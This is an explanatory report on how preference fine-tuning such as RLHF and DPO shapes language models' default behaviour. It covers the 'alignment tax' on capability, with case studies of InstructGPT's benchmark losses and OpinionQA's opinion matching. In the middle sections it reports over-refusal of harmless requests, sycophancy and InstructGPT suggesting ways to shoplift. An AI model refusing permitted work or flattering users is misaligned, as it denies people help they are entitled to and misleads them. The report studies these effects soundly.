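# How preference fine-tuning shapes the default behaviour of language models, and what it costs in capability

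## How preference fine-tuning works and how its effects are measured

A large language model is a program that generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, appending it and repeating. Developers first train the model on a vast collection of documents (pretraining), then train it further until it works as an assistant. Preference fine-tuning is the part of this later training that uses judgements of which of two or more answers is better. It strongly influences the model's default behaviour, meaning what the model does when the prompt does not ask for a particular style, opinion or manner. This includes how long its answers are, which views they lean towards, when it refuses and how confident it sounds. Researchers have also blamed preference fine-tuning for losses, including lower test scores and less varied answers. Much of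 the disagreement about these losses arises because studies make different comparisons.

### From base model to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, only continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then what reads like parts of an almanac, including the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answered in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of both his terms. The base model could already supply the name, and further training changed the text around it.

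Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the first part of that change. Human or model annotators write good answers to example prompts, and the model being trained learns to imitate those answers. It still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but developers count only its errors on the answer. Special markers in the text separate the user's turn from the assistant's. A base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals, whereas after SFT it replies that the capital is Paris.

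SFT trains a model to imitate by making one particular answer more likely, token by token, but it gives no direct information about what to avoid. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) calls the SFT objective an indirect proxy for qualities of a whole answer, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. Comparisons capture those qualities more directly. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer. The judgment is only relative, so the preferred answer can still be wrong if the other was worse.

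Developers use these comparisons in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model on the annotators' choices so that it can score any answer. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

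Current models usually also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward as a simple deterministic function, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the key or a program passes its tests. For example, the developers of Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts.

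Later recipes are more complicated. The Chinese company DeepSeek did the large RLVR run for its reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, early and used preference reward models only in the last stage, alongside more reasoning problems. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training a set of specialist models after a shared round of SFT, then distilling them into one model by training it to match the specialists' token probabilities. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. With such a recipe, there may be no single checkpoint from just before preference fine-tuning, which makes its effects harder to isolate.

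### How choices become probabilities

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to both scores changes nothing. In practice, the reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and it is trained to maximise the probability the formula assigns to the annotators' choices.

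The formula fits one set of scores to all annotators. If 73 out of 100 prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model learns a score gap of about 1, whether the other 27 were careless or belonged to a group with different tastes. Some projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to "better" or "worse" before training.

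RLHF then looks for the language model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the model before preference fine-tuning, normally the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers the new model produces, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under the new model minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows quickly when the new model often gives answers that the reference model would hardly ever give. The number β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference model, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

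The penalty helps prevent over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines. This happens when training pushes too hard, because a reward model is only a stand-in for what people want and is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty preserves some variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. The penalty was still the most popular control of this kind in 2026.

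The objective has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β), rescaled so that all answers to the prompt add up to 1

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, each with a reference probability of 50%. If their rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.5, the odds in favour of the better-rated answer rise by a factor of exp(1/0.5) = exp(2), or about 7.4. Its probability therefore rises from 50% to about 88%.

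Raising the probability from 88% to 100% would add more KL penalty than reward. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the average reward starts at 0.5. Moving to 88% raises the average reward by 0.38 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.16, for a net gain of 0.22. Moving to 100% would raise the average reward by 0.50 but incur a penalty of 0.35, for a net gain of 0.15.

This small example shows several of the effects that people attribute to preference fine-tuning. A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of annotators preferred the answer, yet the trained model gives it 88% of the time, and more than 99.99% of the time if β is 0.1. A fairly modest majority among annotators can therefore become near-uniformity in the model, to a degree that depends on β, a setting users never see. If the better answer had started at 10%, training with the original β would have raised it only to about 45%. Two answers with equal rewards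 keep their original proportions, so a loss of variety among equally good answers needs another cause, such as typicality bias, which is annotators' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two answers.

All of this describes the ideal end point of training. A real model has astronomically many possible answers and a limited number of training steps, so it only moves part of the way towards that point.

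DPO is designed to reach the same end point without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the shared term cancels. Training can therefore fit the language model's probabilities directly to the annotators' choices.

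### The choices made before training starts

Because this mathematics doesn't specify what a good answer is, developers define it, mostly through decisions they make before any training run begins.

Developers choose who annotates the preference data and write the guidelines for annotators. For the most popular models, the annotators are professionals working under contract. Lambert lists as open questions who these people are, how their workplace shapes their choices and how many of them it would take to represent a population. The guidelines can be intricate, with many priorities and corner cases, and it is also unsettled whether annotators follow them or their own taste. Annotators tend to favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with them, and these preferences enter the data even though guidelines often don't mention them. The preference for agreement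 contributes to sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

The prompts also matter, because they determine the situations in which the model learns what people like. Someone who states an opinion in a prompt and then grades the replies may well reward the reply that shares it, and the researcher John Schulman has raised the question of whether a different person should do the grading.

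Finally, a model can replace the human judge. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a model's costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a model compares two answers using a written list of principles, which serves much the same purpose as the guidelines given to human judges. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but carry little systematic bias, while model judgements are consistent but biased. This seems to understate human bias a little, given people's taste for length and flattery, but the worry about models is sound. Model judges do have biases, including a preference for their own answers, and collecting more data does not average out a bias that every judgement shares.

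### What "alignment tax" means

The usual name for capability lost in this process is the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

alignment tax = test score before alignment training − test score after it

A positive number means that the training reduced the model's capability, and a negative one means that it helped. The safety tax is the part of this number that comes from teaching a model to refuse or handle harmful requests.

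The phrase *alignment tax* originally had a broader meaning. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's entry defines it as any disadvantage of making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned. Some authors still use it in roughly this sense. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both lost capability and the complexity of implementing a safety technique as part of the technique's tax.

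Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, applied the term "alignment tax" to language models and measured it. They tested the effect of a prompt, not of preference fine-tuning. They compared the same models with and without a prompt of fourteen example conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did clearly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting text, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. The paper discusses these mixed results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

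The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), warned that developers might never adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, meaning a large loss of capability. It presented RLHF as a low-tax technique, even though it had measured some losses.

People have since used the name for at least three things, including its original sense of lower scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning or code.

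Another effect is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In the classic example, an early chat model would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Researchers measure over-refusal with test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless prompts with risky-sounding words, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains. In the experiments of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training brought two mid-sized models to a success rate above 90% against harmful requests, but also led them to reject over 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. The paper attributes this to spillover, in which training on refusals of toxic prompts also changes the response to any prompt that the model processes in a similar way.

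Extra refusals make a model less useful, but they need not mean it has lost any ability. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of 26 models on cultural knowledge, uses "safety tax" to mean added refusals on sensitive questions. It found that the answers the models did give were no less accurate than before. If a test marked every refusal as a wrong answer, the same result would look like lost knowledge.

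People also use "alignment tax" for lost output diversity (how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ) and for worse calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) treats damaged calibration as a central component of the tax. Liu (2026) applies the term to lost diversity in *The Alignment Tax*. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and for 40% of the questions all ten answers fell into a single group. The two losses are connected because one way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. On those 40% of questions, this method did no better than chance.

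A model can suffer one of these losses without the others, so saying only that it "paid an alignment tax" gives readers little information. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the tax a family of trade-offs and sensibly argues for measuring safety, fit to preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

### Compared with what?

The measured effect also depends on which earlier model we compare the finished assistant with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 60 on some test, the SFT model 66, a helpful-only version 67, and the finished assistant 64. Developers train the helpful-only version on preferences for helpful answers but not to refuse harmful requests. Comparing the assistant with the base model measures the effect of everything after pretraining, a gain of 4 points. Comparing it with the SFT model measures the effect of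 preference fine-tuning as a whole, a loss of 2 points, and comparing it with the helpful-only version measures the effect of safety training alone, a loss of 3.

Published work does not always separate them. Sun and colleagues' formula starts from the pretrained model, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through SFT and preference training. Their results therefore concern the capability lost when safety training is added to an existing assistant. Comparisons between finished products are even less precise, because a refusal that seems to result from training may instead come from a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts before the conversation) or an external filter.

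Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is difficult because the base model does not reliably answer questions and its score depends on how the tester presents the task. Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed their Lambada scores much more than the assistant prompt did.

Research on diversity shows how much this choice can affect the conclusions. Liu followed one family of models through its training and measured the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into a single group. The share was zero for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, instead attribute the tendency to pretraining and argue that later stages reveal or amplify it. They found answers converging in meaning from the SFT stage onwards, and they could produce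 a similar collapse in base models by prompting alone.

These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Liu's main measure groups answers by shared word pairs and counts only total collapse, so it could miss much of the convergence in meaning. When Liu grouped answers by a numerical measure of meaning instead, the 40% figure for TruthfulQA rose to 79%. The training recipe also matters, since Tülu 3's preference-trained model collapsed on only 0.5% of questions. Fortier and colleagues do, however, undermine the idea that the base model is a neutral baseline. If a prompt can make a base model repetitive, part of the difference between it and an assistant may come from how each is prompted.

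### How firmly an effect persists

Prompts also matter after training, because a user can often ask for something other than the model's default behaviour. Steerability is how far a prompt can move a model away from that default. Claims about the effects of preference fine-tuning have three levels of strength, which depend on steerability.

The weakest claim about an effect of preference fine-tuning is that it appears under the default prompt. For example, a question with no further instructions gets an answer that is long, cautious, or much like the last one. This matters in practice, even if the behaviour is easy to change, because anyone who simply types a question will get it. A stronger claim is that the effect persists when the user plainly asks for something else, such as "keep it to two sentences" or "tell me if I'm wrong". The strongest is that it persists under the best prompt anyone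 has found. Only this last claim comes close to meaning that the model has lost a capability, and it is always provisional because someone may find a better prompt.

An effect that persists when the sampling changes may not persist when the prompt does. Liu showed that sameness persists across changes in temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks its tokens, with 62% of questions collapsing at a low temperature and 38% at a high one. This rules out an easy fix through sampling, but it doesn't test prompting. Liu also cites Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from 2025 that recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity without retraining. These figures suggest that the default effect is large, but that much less of it remains with a good prompt.

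The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a positive number, so every answer that was possible before remains possible, though it may become very rare. Changing the prompt changes both the reference probabilities and the rewards, so an answer that is rare under one prompt can be common under another.

Researchers disagree about how far this holds for real models. The shallow alignment hypothesis is that some later training changes refusals and manner more readily than underlying knowledge and reasoning. If so, much of what seems lost should still be recoverable. *EvalSafetyGap* finds support for this in selected models and settings, but no proof that later training affects only style. Lambert rejects the related "superficial" view, that alignment is largely learning a format, and points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach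 a base model long chains of reasoning and raise its scores well beyond mathematics. After heavier training, it is less safe to assume that a prompt will bring the old behaviour back.

This report applies these distinctions to nine cases, from InstructGPT in 2022 to disputes in 2026. The same three questions apply to each case: what did the judgements reward, what changed or was lost in the model, and can a user's prompt undo it?

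## InstructGPT: what forty annotators were told, and the first measured losses

InstructGPT is a group of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3, its 2020 base model, in sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The 2022 paper on them, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reports how much people preferred the new models and how much those models lost on public tests. The figures show how researchers first measured the tax in a model trained with RLHF, but they are a poor guide to its size in 2026, because GPT-3 is now very old and 1.3 billion parameters was small even then.

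The InstructGPT models tested in the research were similar but not identical to the ones OpenAI deployed. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced that InstructGPT would be the default for its customers, notes that the deployed versions used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method.

### The annotators and their data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, using four tests to choose them. The first two measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and when ranking model answers. In the third, candidates answered a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded their answers from 1 to 7. In the fourth, they named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt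 able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third. Because of the first two tests, the screening favoured people whose judgements already matched those of OpenAI's staff.

The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every comparison had been equally close, about 84% of annotators would have sided with the majority each time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A second group, whom OpenAI hired without screening and used only for evaluation, agreed 77% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made the judgements more uniform. To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's judgement on most comparisons, so the reward model had little chance of learning which questions divided people.

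The reward model learned something more general than individual taste. The researchers split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for annotators they had trained on. All the annotators came from the same small pool, though. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The OpinionsQA study later examined whose opinions such annotators pass on.

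The project used three datasets:

- For SFT, there were about 13,000 prompts with written answers. Annotators had made up nearly nine in ten of the prompts themselves.
- For the reward model, there were about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them from customers. An annotator ranked between four and nine answers to each, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.
- For reinforcement learning, there were about 31,000 customer prompts and no human judgements.

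The customers had typed their prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models. Over 96% of the data was in English.

### What OpenAI asked annotators to reward

OpenAI wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims conflict when, for example, a user asks for something dangerous. In such cases, annotators producing training data had to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, the researchers write, "this is what we really care about". Doing the same in training would have required difficult decisions about what the model should refuse to do, which the researchers left for later work.

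The paper reproduces part of the evaluation guidelines. Helpful answers use clear language, address the question the user meant to ask and don't ramble. Truthful answers correct false premises. Annotators could prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law or lending. They were to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant in borderline cases.

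These guidelines influenced later ones. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, borrowed from them but asked annotators only which answer was more helpful, meaning the one they personally found more useful. OpenAI based its *Model Spec* (2024), a public document on how its models should behave, partly on its earlier RLHF documentation, and intended it to guide annotators too.

When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the largest InstructGPT model offered several suggestions, while GPT-3 continued the prompt with more questions, including one about getting away with murder. The researchers attribute InstructGPT's behaviour to their decision to prioritise helpfulness over the other criteria. They chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the model behaved this way. They planned to teach later models to refuse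 some requests, but recognised that this could make the models refuse too often.

InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions, and the researchers suspect this is because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility". Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. Other flaws had more to do with the prompts than with the annotators' judgements. For example, the model accepted the premise that eating socks after meditating is important, which the researchers blame on a shortage of such trick questions in the training data.

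In sentence-completion tests, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the difference disappeared, so politeness had not become a default. When the prompt asked for offensive language, the largest InstructGPT model was more toxic than GPT-3, scoring 0.40 against 0.29 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1. Annotators had rewarded doing what the user asked, so prompts could steer the model further towards either respectful or offensive language.

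### Training compared with prompting

In the main evaluation, annotators compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The unscreened annotators had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

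GPT-3 was at a disadvantage partly because base models respond poorly to bare instructions. They do better with a few-shot prompt, which puts examples of the desired behaviour before the user's request. Two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a contest in which each spent an hour looking for good few-shot prompts, and the team used the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. Against GPT-3 with this prompt, annotators preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, down from 85%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the prompt cut the gap in scores roughly in half, from about 1.7 to 0.9. Even with the prompt, the largest GPT-3 lost to the smallest InstructGPT.

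Training beat prompting in this early comparison. But two people had spent two hours on the prompt, and the same prompt had to work for stories, summaries and chat, so the result shows only that training beat a decent prompt, not the best possible one. OpenAI's announcement describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining.

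These comparisons with GPT-3 combine the effects of SFT and preference fine-tuning. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time, so preference fine-tuning added a clear gain beyond SFT.

OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers point out that question answering and classification, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The losses that make up the tax also appeared on tests of the easily scored kind, which resemble a minority of customers' requests.

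### The losses on public tests

The paper gives scores for GPT-3, the SFT model and two versions of the RLHF model. "PPO" is the version trained with ordinary RLHF, named after proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that adjusts the model. "PPO-ptx" was also trained on pretraining text during RLHF, and OpenAI calls this version InstructGPT. The table shows scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models.

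| Test | Examples in prompt? | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions on a paragraph) | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with counting and comparing) | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| QuAC (a series of questions on one passage) | yes | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| | no | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
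| French-to-English translation | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| | no | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

With examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored about 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 13 below on translation, 9 on QuAC, 7 on DROP and 3 on HellaSwag. It scored higher than GPT-3 on some tests, including RTE, a small test of whether a passage supports a conclusion, where it got 71% right and GPT-3 got 61%.

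Some of the loss came from SFT rather than preference fine-tuning. Without examples in the prompt, the SFT model's score on DROP had already fallen from 27.5 to 15.8, which is most of the total fall. On translation, SFT lowered scores by 2 to 5 points and RLHF by a further 8 to 13. This division is approximate because OpenAI started RLHF from a different SFT model than the one in the table, trained on two passes through the written answers instead of sixteen, with some pretraining text mixed in.

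Some of the loss may also come from the format of the answers. DROP and SQuADv2 use an F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer in a full sentence scores lower. Examples in the prompt show the model what form of answer to give. They raised the finished InstructGPT's DROP score from 15.2 to 33.3, close to GPT-3's 35.3. Examples did not recover the loss in translation, where they raised the PPO model's score by only about 2 points.

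On SQuADv2, DROP and translation with examples, the largest PPO model lost more points than either of the smaller ones. OpenAI had tried only two learning rates for it because of the cost, so poorer tuning may have contributed. Anthropic's assistant of the same year showed the opposite pattern, in which small models got worse and large ones improved.

### Why pretraining text helped and a larger KL penalty did not

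PPO-ptx adds a third term to the usual RLHF objective:

average reward − β × KL penalty + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary documents well. OpenAI drew the documents at random from GPT-3's pretraining data and used eight for every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. In trials on the smallest model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP and reduced reward only slightly. A value of 27.8 worked well at every model size.

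With examples in the prompt, this restored the largest model's SQuADv2 and QuAC scores in full, took HellaSwag above GPT-3, and recovered about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. Without examples, SQuADv2 stayed 4 points below GPT-3, translation 5 and DROP 12. Annotators liked the PPO and PPO-ptx models about equally, so customers lost little from the change.

The smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of its size, though the other RLHF models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3 did. The researchers also warn that training on pretraining text can bring back unwanted behaviour found in that text.

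Raising β, the strength of the KL penalty, did not fully restore performance on DROP and SQuADv2, and it sharply reduced reward. OpenAI tested this on the smallest model without pretraining text, measuring the penalty against GPT-3 itself and raising β to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value.

The likely reason is that the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the models on answers to customers' prompts. It limits the changes that annotators liked, but it doesn't constrain how the model handles a French sentence or a reading test unless a customer sends one. The same weights handle all of these tasks, so training that changes answers to customers can disrupt the others without raising the penalty. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text and leaves the model freer to change how it answers customers, but it didn't fully prevent losses. When OpenAI trained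 the smallest PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them.

### Averaging the models from before and after

Few outside developers can copy OpenAI's remedy, because companies seldom release their pretraining data. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looks for a remedy that doesn't need that data. It treats the tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier skills while learning new ones.

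Most of their experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model that is very small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained it on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the language model learned to imitate those answers. The researchers measured every loss against the SFT model, so their figures isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning better than OpenAI's do. As training went on and the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so the size of the loss, and even whether there was a loss or a gain, depended on when training stopped.

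Their remedy was to average the two models, weight by weight:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before RLHF + α × weight after RLHF

An α of 0 gives the old model and an α of 1 gives the new one. A developer can try many values with little compute, because none of them requires further training. Plotting each resulting model's reward against its test scores produces a trade-off curve.

Lin and colleagues plotted the same kind of curve for other remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added parameters. All of them reduced the tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging kept higher test scores than nearly every alternative at the same level of reward. It also beat KL penalties of three strengths, in line with OpenAI's experience.

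They could also test OpenAI's approach, because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public. Mixing in up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The researchers suggest that even this much text was too little to cover every skill, since it was a tiny fraction of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining. OpenAI's results look similar, in that performance recovered more on SQuADv2 than on translation.

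The proposed explanation for why averaging works is that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and a model with access to both sets fails less often. Averaging should help most where the two tasks have much in common, as in the early layers of a network, which deal with basic properties of words. The proof covers only a simplified classifier, but an experiment supports the idea. Averaging just the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers raised both the reward and the test scores.

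The researchers then gave the early, middle and late layers different values of α. On Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains were small, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the tax remained.

Later work supports parts of this account. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models with their earlier checkpoints. They counted the questions that the earlier checkpoint answered correctly and the later model got wrong, because an unchanged average can hide equal numbers of losses and gains. InstructGPT's full recovery on SQuADv2 could hide such a swap. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, going from the base model to the assistant caused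 low to moderate forgetting, mostly of culture and factual knowledge, alongside clear gains in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues caution that a model may still have the knowledge behind a newly wrong answer, even if the test no longer elicits it.

They found that model merging, the family of methods that includes averaging, did not reliably reduce forgetting. But in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version restored calibration while maintaining or improving accuracy. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that intermediate mixtures often do better than either original model on overall measures of preference. Averaging is easy to try on a particular model, but a developer has to test whether it worked.

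## OpinionQA: whose opinions a model gives by default

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, which raises the question of whose views this kind of training passes on. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put opinion-poll questions to language models and compared the answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. The nine models they tested, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are now long out of date. Four were base models, and the developers had trained the other five further on human feedback.

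### How the comparison works

A poll gives a distribution of answers, such as 40% for one option and 30% for the next. To get a comparable distribution from a model, the researchers showed it a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token. They set aside the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%.

They then scored how similar the two distributions were:

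similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1), averaged over all questions

The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted in steps along the scale of options. Suppose a question has four options running from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone polled picks "a great deal". A model that always picks the second option is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. A measure that ignores the order of the options, such as KL divergence, would be the same for both models.

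The score also depends on how spread out the model's answers are. If the public splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four options, a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, while one that gives each option 25% of the time scores 0.83. A model can therefore score well without favouring any option. This may be why ada, the smallest base model, matched every ideological group better than any other model.

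### What changed after training on human feedback

The table compares davinci, OpenAI's large base model, with text-davinci-003, the newest of its feedback-trained models in the study.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
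| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The newer model was less similar to every group in the table, although people often summarise this result as a move towards liberals. It differed most from conservatives and people on low incomes, so liberals and high earners became the closest matches. OpenAI's feedback-trained models also matched well-educated people best, whereas the base models had been closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics.

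Much of the general fall came from text-davinci-003 concentrating on a single answer, giving one option a probability above 0.99 on most questions. Its answers showed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, a level not found among real Democrats. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers towards its most common one, the model closely matched the typical liberal or moderate answer. Its answers reflected the majority view of these groups but not their internal disagreement. RLHF can produce this sharpening because its ideal solution turns a modest majority among annotators into a near-certain answer.

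The groups whose opinions the models matched best after feedback training resemble the young, college-educated contractors in the InstructGPT paper. People over 65, whom OpenAI had hardly recruited, were among the worst matches. But it is not public who annotated for OpenAI's commercial models, and older people matched the base models poorly too. Training on feedback does not always produce this shift, since AI21's feedback-trained model still behaved much like a base model. The study also does not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, because its feedback-trained group mixes supervised and reinforcement learning.

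### Asking a model to answer as someone else

The researchers also tested whether a prompt could correct the mismatch. They asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish people. The prompt specified the group through an earlier survey answer, a short biographical reply, or a direct instruction to pretend. For each question, the researchers kept whichever version came closest to the group's real answers, which biased the test in favour of prompting.

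Most of these early models moved closer to the group they were asked to imitate, but the improvement was modest and about the same for every group. A model that matched liberals better than conservatives by default therefore still did so when asked to imitate each group.

### Dialects, languages and countries

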